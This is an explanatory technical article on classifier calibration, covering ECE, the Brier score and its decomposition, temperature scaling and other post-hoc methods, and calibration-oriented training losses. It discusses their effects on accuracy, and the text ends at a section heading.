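# Uncertainty quantification, robustness and accuracy in deployed models

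## What accuracy, calibration and robustness measure

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a user can trust a given prediction. Robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when its inputs differ from its training data, either because the world has changed or because somebody has tampered with the inputs. Hospitals, carmakers and banks want both from the models they deploy. Some techniques for achieving them reduce ordinary accuracy, as engineers often suspect, but others do not. Telling which techniques do so requires distinguishing several quantities that people often conflate when they call a model "reliable".

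### Answers, confidence and headline accuracy

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For a photograph of a skin lesion it might output a probability of 0.7 for "mole", 0.2 for "melanoma" and 0.1 for "wart". The model's answer is the most probable class, and its confidence is the probability of that class, here 0.7. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as a function that returns both the answer and the confidence.

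Headline accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model answers correctly. Some models may abstain, and an abstention counts as not correct, so a model cannot raise its headline accuracy by declining hard cases. Headline accuracy does not depend on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer at 51% confidence lowers it as much as one at 99%, although the second is far more likely to mislead whoever relies on it.

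### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The standard measure of departure from it is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into M groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

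$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

N is the number of predictions, and n_m is the number in group m. For example, a model might make 100 predictions at only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Overall accuracy is 71%, and average confidence is 78%. The gap between these averages is only 0.07 because the model is overconfident in the upper group and underconfident in the lower one, so the errors partly cancel. Grouping is meant to prevent this cancellation, though the grouped estimate has its own bias.

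The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error, which often matters in practice. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the miscalibration that remains in modern networks is usually overconfidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the reverse in three recent image models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the models were right more often than their confidence implied. Neither a broad survey nor an experiment on a few image models can show whether a particular deployed model is overconfident or underconfident, so an engineer has to measure the direction of its error as well as the size.

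Calibration in this sense also covers only the top answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a stricter version in which the whole list of probabilities must match the observed frequencies. That version matters when an unlikely class has serious consequences, as with the 0.2 probability for melanoma above.

### The Brier score and its two parts

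A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities that is best in expectation when the stated probability is the true one. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, which came out of weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no event it is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Lane notes that the original definition ran from 0 to 2; the version here runs from 0 to 1, and figures on the two scales are not comparable.)

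To see why it is proper, suppose that rain has a true probability q and a forecaster states p. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when p = q. Many plausible scores are not minimized by stating one's true belief. If the score were the average absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believed there was a 70% chance of rain would expect a score of 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. Because lower scores are better, the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

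The same algebra works for a whole set of predictions. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits the split to Sanders in 1963, and *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes it out for predictions that take K distinct values:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2 \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

where p_k is the probability stated in group k and a_k the frequency with which the event in fact occurred there. The first sum is the calibration part. The second, the refinement part, is small when the groups have frequencies near 0 or 1, that is, when the predictions separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not.

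For the 100 predictions in the table, with "the answer is right" as the event, the score of 0.218 is the sum of a calibration part of 0.0145 and a refinement part of 0.2035. Relabelling the two confidences as 0.75 and 0.65 reduces both the ECE and the calibration part to zero, but the refinement part stays at 0.2035 and the model still gets 71 answers right. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the calibration part is the loss that the best possible relabelling of the outputs would remove, and the refinement part is the loss that would remain.

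The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, though people often read it as a measure of calibration alone. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 language models and asked each for a confidence with its answer. They conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models behind that claim tied at a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer in the same study scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, against 82.7% for the most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Stating 70.5% on every question would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer must have been good at telling sound answers from guesses. The score alone doesn't show how well calibrated the volunteer or Gemini was. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the value a random guesser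 gets by stating 25% every time.

### Calibrated and useless, accurate and overconfident

A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days and the forecast is always 30%, it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show why calibration is not enough. Carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, getting wet without one causes 3, and the other two cases cause none. Carrying the umbrella therefore minimizes expected annoyance whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%.

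One carries the umbrella every day under the constant 30% forecast, at an average loss of 0.70. A second forecaster, also calibrated, states 45% on half the days and 15% on the other half. One then carries the umbrella only on the 45% days, and the average loss falls to 0.50. Both forecasters have the same headline accuracy, 70%, because "dry" is the most probable outcome in every forecast, and both have an ECE of zero. Only the refinement part differs, at 0.21 for the first and about 0.19 for the second.

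*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) makes the same point with examples of a classifier's confidence in its own answers. In these examples, an image classifier is right on half its inputs, and four methods are compared for attaching a confidence to each answer. One method gives every answer the same confidence, while each of the other three divides the images into two halves. Applying the formulas above to the figures in these examples gives the following results.

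| Confidence on the two halves | Share correct | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Accuracy is 50% in every row. The last method has the worst Brier score, but it separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the third. A user with labelled data could therefore find the right cut-off. Without labels, a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the stated confidences would accept every answer, because 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, but only 50% of them would be right.

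A recent test of a frontier language model gave a result close to that last row. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 50% for every conjecture would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Calibration accounts for about 0.27 of the Brier score and refinement for only about 0.08, calculated from the study's table of confidence bands. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, which is better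 than chance. That 71% is a loose estimate because there were only nine successes and the model selected the problems itself, but the overconfidence is much too large for chance to explain.

A highly accurate model can also be overconfident. A model that is right 95% of the time but states 99.9% confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05, and its stated confidence can't be used to tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

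The true conditional probabilities are the frequencies of each class among all inputs that the model cannot distinguish. They are calibrated by definition, and choosing the most probable class under them gives the highest accuracy any classifier could reach from the same inputs. As the ICLR Blogposts piece points out, they also separate cases as well as possible, because the ambiguity they leave is irreducible. Accuracy and calibrated uncertainty therefore do not conflict in principle. Conflicts in practice come from limited data, imperfect training and requirements that go beyond ordinary test inputs.

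### Robustness, and two sources of uncertainty

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated limit, such as a small maximum change to each pixel of an image. Robust accuracy means little unless the limit and the method of attack are also reported. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur without an attacker, for example when a hospital installs a new scanner or a road is foggy.

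Uncertainty has two sources, which call for different remedies. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, illustrates them with a fair die and a weather forecast. Nobody can predict a single roll of the die, even with full knowledge of the odds. This noise is called aleatoric uncertainty. Weather models are uncertain partly because they lack data and leave out some of the physics. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would reduce. One cannot tell from a confidence of 0.5 alone which kind it reflects.

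The boundary depends on what the model can observe. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the uniform odds by using information that other players ignored. But when a model's inputs are fixed, noise limits its accuracy, and no technique for handling uncertainty can raise that limit.

### Three ways to affect headline accuracy

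Accuracy loss is how far headline accuracy falls, in percentage points, compared with a stated reference model that doesn't use the technique. How a technique can lower accuracy depends on what it changes.

Some techniques change only the reported confidence. The usual example is temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities using a single number after training. It preserves the order of the classes, so the answers and accuracy stay exactly the same unless something downstream acts on the confidence. For example, if a system abstains when confidence is below 80%, temperature scaling can change which inputs it abstains on.

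Other techniques change which inputs the model answers. These can lower headline accuracy, and the size of the drop depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, the image classifier from the table could abstain on the half of its inputs where it is less confident. If its confidences are 0.8 and 0.2, accuracy on the answered inputs rises from 50% to 80%, while headline accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, accuracy on the answered inputs rises only to 60%, and headline accuracy falls to 30%. Abstention can never raise headline accuracy when the answers themselves stay the same, because withholding a correct answer lowers it and withholding a wrong one leaves it unchanged.

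The remaining techniques change the trained model and can raise or lower its accuracy. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer image network through training and tracked its log loss, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Late in training, the log loss on test data got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who kept the earlier network for its better probabilities would have given up about two percentage points of accuracy. No formula predicts the size of this difference, so someone has to train both versions and compare them.

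Whether better calibration means giving up accuracy depends on which models are compared. Hekler and colleagues measured 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a recent image model, against 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Compared with the unadjusted ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer is better calibrated but 4.4 points less accurate. However, temperature scaling brought ConvNeXt's ECE below the Vision Transformer's on the same kind of data without reducing ConvNeXt's accuracy. Choosing the Vision Transformer over the scaled ConvNeXt therefore gives up 4.4 points of accuracy with no gain in calibration.

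A weak reference model understates the accuracy lost to robustness training. If a model trained for robustness reaches 90% clean accuracy, it loses two percentage points compared with a well-tuned ordinary model at 92%, but appears to gain one compared with a poorly tuned model at 89%. To make a usable claim, researchers therefore need to name the reference model, give both models the same training data and comparable tuning, and test them on the same inputs.

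## Adjusting confidence after training

Temperature scaling fits a single number to labelled data that the model was not trained on. More flexible methods fit more numbers and can correct more kinds of error, but most can also change the model's answers, which temperature scaling never does.

### Dividing the logits by one number

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Temperature scaling adds one step before softmax, dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

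$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the skin-lesion classifier computes logits of 2 for "mole", 1 for "melanoma" and 0 for "wart". Setting T to 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged.

| T | Mole | Melanoma | Wart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 concentrates them on the top class. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so the answer is "mole" at every temperature, and accuracy is unchanged on any test set.

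Some models return only probabilities, not logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same output as dividing the logits by T. At T = 2, this means taking the square root of each probability and then rescaling.

To choose T, an engineer runs the model on a calibration set and finds the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the average of −log p for the true class. For example, a calibration set might contain 100 images that all produce the logits (2, 1, 0), of which 50 are moles, 31 are melanomas and 19 are warts. The cross-entropy is 1.52 at T = 0.5, 1.10 at T = 1, 1.03 at T = 2 and 1.04 at T = 4. The best temperature is about 2, which lowers the confidence in "mole" from 67% to roughly 50%, the actual share of moles. In a real calibration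 set the logits differ from image to image, but the calculation is the same.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that the cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so a search for the minimum cannot get stuck in a false one. Guo and colleagues needed only about ten steps of a standard optimiser to find it. But when Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues ran the 2017 code on 1,365 combinations of model and data for *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2026), it often failed to converge. On average, it raised the log loss by 0.028, while a sound implementation lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the fault.

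The temperature setting in chatbots uses the same arithmetic, but a chatbot usually draws each next word at random from the probabilities, so a different temperature produces different text. Changing the temperature is guaranteed to leave answers unchanged only if the system always returns the most probable class.

### How much calibration improves

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. It became standard in machine learning after Guo and colleagues tried it in 2017 on 19 pairings of a network with a dataset. The ECE fell in 18 of them. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and for a 161-layer network on ImageNet it fell from 6.3% to 2.0%. The ECE rose only for a network that sorted Reuters news articles, from 0.85% to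 0.91%, a negligible change on a test set of 2,189 articles. The method cannot change the test error, which stayed the same in all 19 cases.

Later results are less uniform. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) applied temperature scaling to 13 ImageNet networks, using 1,000 calibration images. The ECE fell for 11 networks and rose for two that were already fairly well calibrated, including InceptionV4, where it went from 0.032 to 0.046. This can happen because the temperature is chosen to minimise cross-entropy rather than ECE.

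Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by log loss on 65 tabular datasets and found no statistically significant difference between temperature scaling and no adjustment. Most of their models had stopped training when log loss on held-out data was lowest, which probably left less overconfidence to remove. Although temperature scaling is guaranteed not to reduce accuracy, it may not improve calibration, so an engineer has to measure whether it does.

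### Why other linear adjustments can change answers

Temperature scaling belongs to a family of linear adjustments, which replace the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a square table of multipliers and b is a list of offsets. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling uses every entry in W, so the logit for "wart" can also affect the adjusted logit for "melanoma". Both methods can change the model's answer. For example, if vector scaling adds 1.5 to the melanoma logit, (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 2.5, 0) and the answer changes from "mole" to "melanoma".

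Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a linear adjustment keeps the same top class, or the same tie for the top, for every possible list of logits, then its output is identical to that of temperature scaling at some T. They do this by applying the adjustment to a few simple lists of logits and working out what W and b must be.

1. The logits (0, 0, 0) are a three-way tie, and the adjusted logits are just the offsets b. These must also tie, so the three offsets are equal.
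2. The logits (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) both have mole and wart tied for the top. The adjusted logits for mole and wart must therefore be equal in both cases. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the melanoma logit contributes equally to the adjusted logits for mole and wart. By the same argument, each class's logit contributes one common amount, α, to all the other classes.
3. Going back to (1, 1, 1), the three-way tie forces each class's multiplier for its own logit to exceed its α by the same amount, β.

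The adjusted logit for class k is then

$$(Wz+b)_k = \beta z_k + (\alpha_1 z_1 + \alpha_2 z_2 + \alpha_3 z_3 + \gamma),$$

where γ is the common offset. The bracket is the same for every class, and softmax ignores anything added equally to all the logits. Only βz remains, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/β. Finally, the logits (1, 0, 0) must keep "mole" on top, so β is positive.

The theorem concerns every possible list of logits, so a particular fitted matrix might still leave all the answers on a given test set unchanged, or correct more of them than it makes wrong. The theorem also does not rule out non-linear methods. For example, a small neural network can compute a different temperature for each input. This preserves every answer because all of an input's logits are still divided by the same number.

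Wenger and colleagues use a different non-linear method, passing every logit through a single fitted curve. A curve that always rises would preserve the model's answers, but their fitting procedure does not guarantee one. In their tests, accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 percentage points, but the accuracy of a small digit-recognition network fell from 96.3% to 95.2%.

### What flexible methods can cost

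Other methods fit a separate function for each class. The function converts the model's probability for that class into how often the class occurs when the model gives that probability. The best-known method is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. The system then picks the class with the largest converted probability. Because each class has its own function, the ranking of the classes can change. For example, if the mole function converts 0.45 to 0.35 and the melanoma function converts 0.40 to 0.42, the answer changes from "mole" to "melanoma".

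Guo and colleagues compared several methods on the same network. The figures below are for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 calibration images.

| Method | Numbers to fit | ECE | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 16.53% | 72.17% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 72.17% | 0 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 72.18% | −0.01 |
| Isotonic regression, one class at a time | depends on the data | 4.99% | 71.59% | 0.58 |
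| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 61.23% | 10.94 |

Matrix scaling made both accuracy and calibration worse. It had about two parameters to fit for every calibration image, so it fit noise in the calibration set. Vector scaling was harmless here because its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, making it almost the same as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling did little damage when there were few classes. On film-review sentences in five classes, it cut the ECE from 6.7% to 2.4% and raised accuracy by one percentage point, though with 2,210 test sentences that gain could be due to chance.

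The largest accuracy losses come from the ImageNet experiments by Wenger and colleagues, who applied the one-class-at-a-time approach to 1,000 classes. They measured the following for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 76.1% | 0.044 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.1% | 0.034 |
| Platt scaling, one class at a time | 47.1% | 0.088 |
| Isotonic regression, one class at a time | 48.1% | 0.272 |
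| Bayesian binning, one class at a time | 26.6% | 0.164 |

(Bayesian binning sorts the stated probabilities into groups in many different ways and averages the results.)

The calibration set had 1,000 images for 1,000 classes. A random sample of that size contains no images from about 37% of the classes. For each missing class, isotonic regression fits a function that is zero everywhere, so the system can never predict that class. Losing 37% of the classes would alone reduce accuracy from 76.1% to about 48%, which is almost exactly the measured accuracy.

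Isotonic regression loses much less accuracy when it has more calibration data. Guo and colleagues had 25,000 calibration images for ImageNet, and isotonic regression lowered their 161-layer network's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Histogram binning, which replaces all the probabilities in a band with a single observed frequency, still lowered the same network's accuracy by about 26 points.

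### What flexible methods can gain

Since temperature scaling cannot change answers, it cannot correct wrong ones either. Berta and colleagues give a formula that shows when this matters. For a yes-or-no classifier whose logits z follow a normal distribution within each class, the true probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}\mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az^2+bz+c)}}.$$

Temperature scaling can fit only b. a is zero when the logits are equally spread out in both classes, and c depends partly on how common each class is.

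Suppose an engineer trains a disease classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Its logits average +2 for the sick and −2 for the healthy, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on data with equal numbers of each, but only 10% of patients in the clinic are sick. The formula then gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = −2.2. A clinic patient with a logit of 0 has a 10% chance of being sick, but temperature scaling gives 50% for any T. The classifier is right for 84% of the clinic's patients. Subtracting 2.2 from the logit raises this to 93%, because it changes many weak "sick" answers to "healthy".

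Wenger and colleagues also found that calibration can improve accuracy. Their one-layer network classified scans of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not with 59.3% accuracy. Isotonic regression raised this to 65.0% using 1,000 calibration images, which is plenty for two classes, while temperature scaling left it unchanged.

Berta and colleagues try to keep the flexibility of matrix scaling without its overfitting. They apply temperature scaling first, and then fit a full matrix while penalising every departure from the temperature-scaled result. With K classes and n calibration examples, they minimise

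$$\text{log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\left(\lVert b\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2\right) + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\lVert M\rVert^2,$$

where b holds the offsets, v holds the changes to each class's own multiplier, and M holds the multipliers that link different classes. When calibration data are scarce, the penalties are heavy and the result stays close to temperature scaling. As n grows the penalties fade, and the matrix can correct more complicated errors.

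This worked well for the quality of the probabilities. The table gives average changes over the 1,365 experiments, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

| Method | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Matrix scaling with penalties | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

Matrix scaling with penalties was also the only method to beat all the others in log loss by a statistically significant margin. Its advantage over temperature scaling was often small on image networks. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it improved the log loss by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues left matrix scaling out for ImageNet because 1,000 classes would require more than a million fitted parameters.

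They did not report accuracy, so their method's effect on it is unknown. Mattei and Loureiro's theorem shows that the method can change answers unless the fitted matrix reduces to temperature scaling. Accuracy can fall slightly even when log loss improves, since a method can improve thousands of probabilities while turning a few right answers into wrong ones. Engineers who adopt the method should compare accuracy before and after on a validation set. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for classifiers that are already very accurate, which have the most right answers that could become wrong.

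### What a single temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling needs labelled data that the model has not trained on. Where labels are expensive, as when doctors must examine every scan, each example used for calibration is one fewer for training. The labelled data must also resemble the inputs the model will receive in deployment, because a temperature that suits one set of conditions can be wrong for another.

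A small calibration set can push the temperature in the wrong direction. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every calibration example right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting drives every confidence towards 100%. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 calibration examples, and scaling would then make an overconfident model more overconfident.

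One remedy is to require the temperature T to be at least 1, so that scaling can only lower confidence. However, this prevents scaling from correcting underconfident models, which include some recent image models. Another is smoothing, which in effect adds a few imaginary errors to the calibration data so that the best temperature stays above zero.

A single temperature cannot correct calibration errors that differ between groups. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier assigns 80% confidence to every answer at two hospitals with equal numbers of patients. It is right 90% of the time at Hospital A and 70% of the time at Hospital B. Across all patients it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero and the best single temperature is 1. Any other temperature would move the confidence at both hospitals in the same direction, improving calibration at one and worsening it at the other.

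Separate temperatures of about 0.63 for Hospital A and 1.64 for Hospital B would solve the problem. But each hospital would need its own calibration set, and a smaller set is more likely to contain no errors. The engineer would also have to know that the hospitals differ, which they could not tell from the overall ECE. The same difficulty arises when errors vary with an unrecorded feature of the input, such as image quality.

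### When a system acts on the confidence

Temperature scaling can change what a system does even though it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. Suppose a clinic files a result automatically when the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.6 and sends everything else to a doctor. For a lesion with logits (2, 1, 0), the classifier answers "mole" before and after scaling. Its confidence is 0.67 before scaling, so the clinic files the result. Scaling with T = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.51, so the result goes to a doctor.

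Before scaling, the clinic would have filed all 100 of the calibration images described earlier as moles and been wrong about 50 of them. After scaling, it would file none, because it would be applying the 0.6 rule to calibrated probabilities. If a referral to a doctor counts as an abstention, headline accuracy on these images falls from 50% to zero, even though the classifier's own accuracy has not changed.

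Lowering the threshold would restore many of the automatic decisions, but not always for the same inputs. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reorder the inputs by confidence. At T = 1, an image with logits (1.4, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.670, slightly above the 0.665 for an image with logits (2, 1, 0). At T = 2, the first image has the lower confidence, 0.502 against 0.506. An engineer should therefore fit the temperature before setting any threshold for abstaining.

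## Changing the training or averaging several models

Temperature scaling does not change the model. An engineer can instead train the model with a different loss, or train several models and average their probabilities. Either approach can change the answers. A different loss has raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. Averaging usually raises accuracy, and its main drawback is the extra computing time.

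### How calibration losses work

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy on their training data. The loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class, so it reaches zero only when p is 1. A large network eventually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce the loss only by raising its confidence. It still makes mistakes on new data, so it ends up overconfident.

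Label smoothing counters this by softening the labels. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target for class k becomes

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With α = 0.05, the label of a mole in the three-class skin example changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.967, 0.017, 0.017). Once the model's confidence in "mole" passes 0.967, training pushes it back down.

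Focal loss keeps the labels but multiplies the cross-entropy loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, often with γ = 2. An example with p = 0.5 contributes about 7 times as much loss as one with p = 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 164 times as much under focal loss with γ = 2. Examples that the model already classifies with high confidence therefore have almost no influence on training.

Neither loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the only classes are "melanoma" and "not melanoma", and 90% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas. The expected loss for these lesions is lowest when the model predicts an 88% probability of melanoma under label smoothing with α = 0.05, and about 69% under focal loss with γ = 2. A model that minimized either expected loss would therefore be underconfident. The losses can still improve calibration because real networks overfit, which makes them overconfident,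 and the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the network and the data.

In this example the best answer is still "melanoma" under both losses. With unlimited data and perfect training, neither loss would change the answer to any two-class question. Accuracy changes in practice because data are limited. A loss that doesn't reward extreme confidence can make a network less likely to memorise mislabelled examples, which helps on new data. But it can also weaken the training signal that separates similar classes. Focal loss also gives extra weight to examples the network gets wrong, some of which are mislabelled.

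Other methods add a separate calibration term to cross-entropy. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, save a copy of the network from early in training and use it as a reference. Their loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\, D(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D(q \,\|\, p).$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The first D term penalises the network for moving away from the early copy's probabilities. The second uses probabilities q, which depend on how close the example is to the average of each class in the early copy's internal representation. Xie and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for α and β.

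Apart from a constant, this loss is the same as cross-entropy with the blended target

$$t_k = \frac{y_k + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}}_k + \beta\, q_k}{1+\alpha+\beta},$$

multiplied by 1 + α + β. It is a form of label smoothing in which the amount of smoothing depends on the example. With α = β = 0.2, an easy image to which the early copy gave 0.98 and the class averages gave 0.95 has a target of 0.99. A hard image with 0.6 and 0.5 has a target of 0.87.

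### What the losses did to accuracy

Xie and colleagues compared these losses on the same networks. The table gives their ResNet-50 results, averaged over three training runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.57% | 0.034 | 76.75% | 0.092 | 64.45% | 0.055 |
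| Label smoothing | 94.78% | 0.037 | 76.77% | 0.040 | 63.58% | 0.038 |
| Focal loss | 94.40% | 0.018 | 75.88% | 0.018 | 62.94% | 0.016 |
| Early-copy reference | 94.63% | 0.005 | 77.66% | 0.013 | 65.31% | 0.014 |

Focal loss improved calibration on all three datasets but lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points. With the deeper ResNet-101, it also lowered accuracy on all three, by up to 2.1 points. Label smoothing's effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 0.9 across the two networks, and it made calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10. The early-copy method raised accuracy by up to 1.3 points in seven of 12 pairings of image network and dataset, and lowered it by up to 0.35 points in the other five. Many of these changes are no bigger than the variation between training runs.

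The results for language models were also mixed. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 0.9 points lower with focal loss than with cross-entropy on one set of questions, and 0.2 points higher on another.

Some methods had much larger effects. MaC-Cal, which uses random masking during training, cut the ECE of the DenseNet-121 network on CIFAR-100 from 0.084 to 0.014, but accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.9%. The early-copy method reached an ECE of 0.011 on the same network and data with 76.3% accuracy, so good calibration did not require losing five points of accuracy. A variant of mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 76.8% to 78.5% and cut its ECE from 0.092 to 0.020.

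Xie and colleagues did not include temperature scaling among the methods they compared. This matters because the obvious alternative to a calibration loss is to train with cross-entropy and rescale afterwards. The 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.013 on CIFAR-100 that way at no cost in accuracy, whereas focal loss gave ResNet-50 an ECE of 0.018 and lost 0.9 points. Part of the accuracy that calibration losses give up may therefore buy nothing on ordinary test data. (Xie and colleagues argue that adjustments made after training work poorly when conditions change, which is a separate reason to prefer a calibration loss.)

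### VOLTA and the case against added terms

Ray and Srivastava (2026) take the opposite approach in *VOLTA* and drop the added loss terms. Their classifier learns one reference point, or prototype, for each class and compares each input with the prototypes. An earlier version used additional losses, but the simplified version uses only cross-entropy, followed by temperature scaling. The paper's subtitle refers to the "surprising ineffectiveness" of the additional losses.

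Ray and Srivastava compared VOLTA with ten other methods, using three training runs for each. On CIFAR-10, they report accuracy of up to 86.4% and an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the other methods. They describe VOLTA's accuracy as "competitive or superior" and conclude that it matched or beat most of the alternatives. Some alternatives may still have been more accurate, so this doesn't establish that VOLTA sacrifices no accuracy.

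An accuracy of 86.4% is also low for CIFAR-10, on which Xie and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 94.6%. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so the eight-point gap does not measure how much accuracy VOLTA loses, but it is unclear whether VOLTA would match a stronger reference model. The calibration results raise a similar doubt. Temperature scaling was one of the ten alternatives, and if the reported range covers all of them, its ECE was at least 0.044. This is poor for a method that has done much better on the harder CIFAR-100.

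### Longer training

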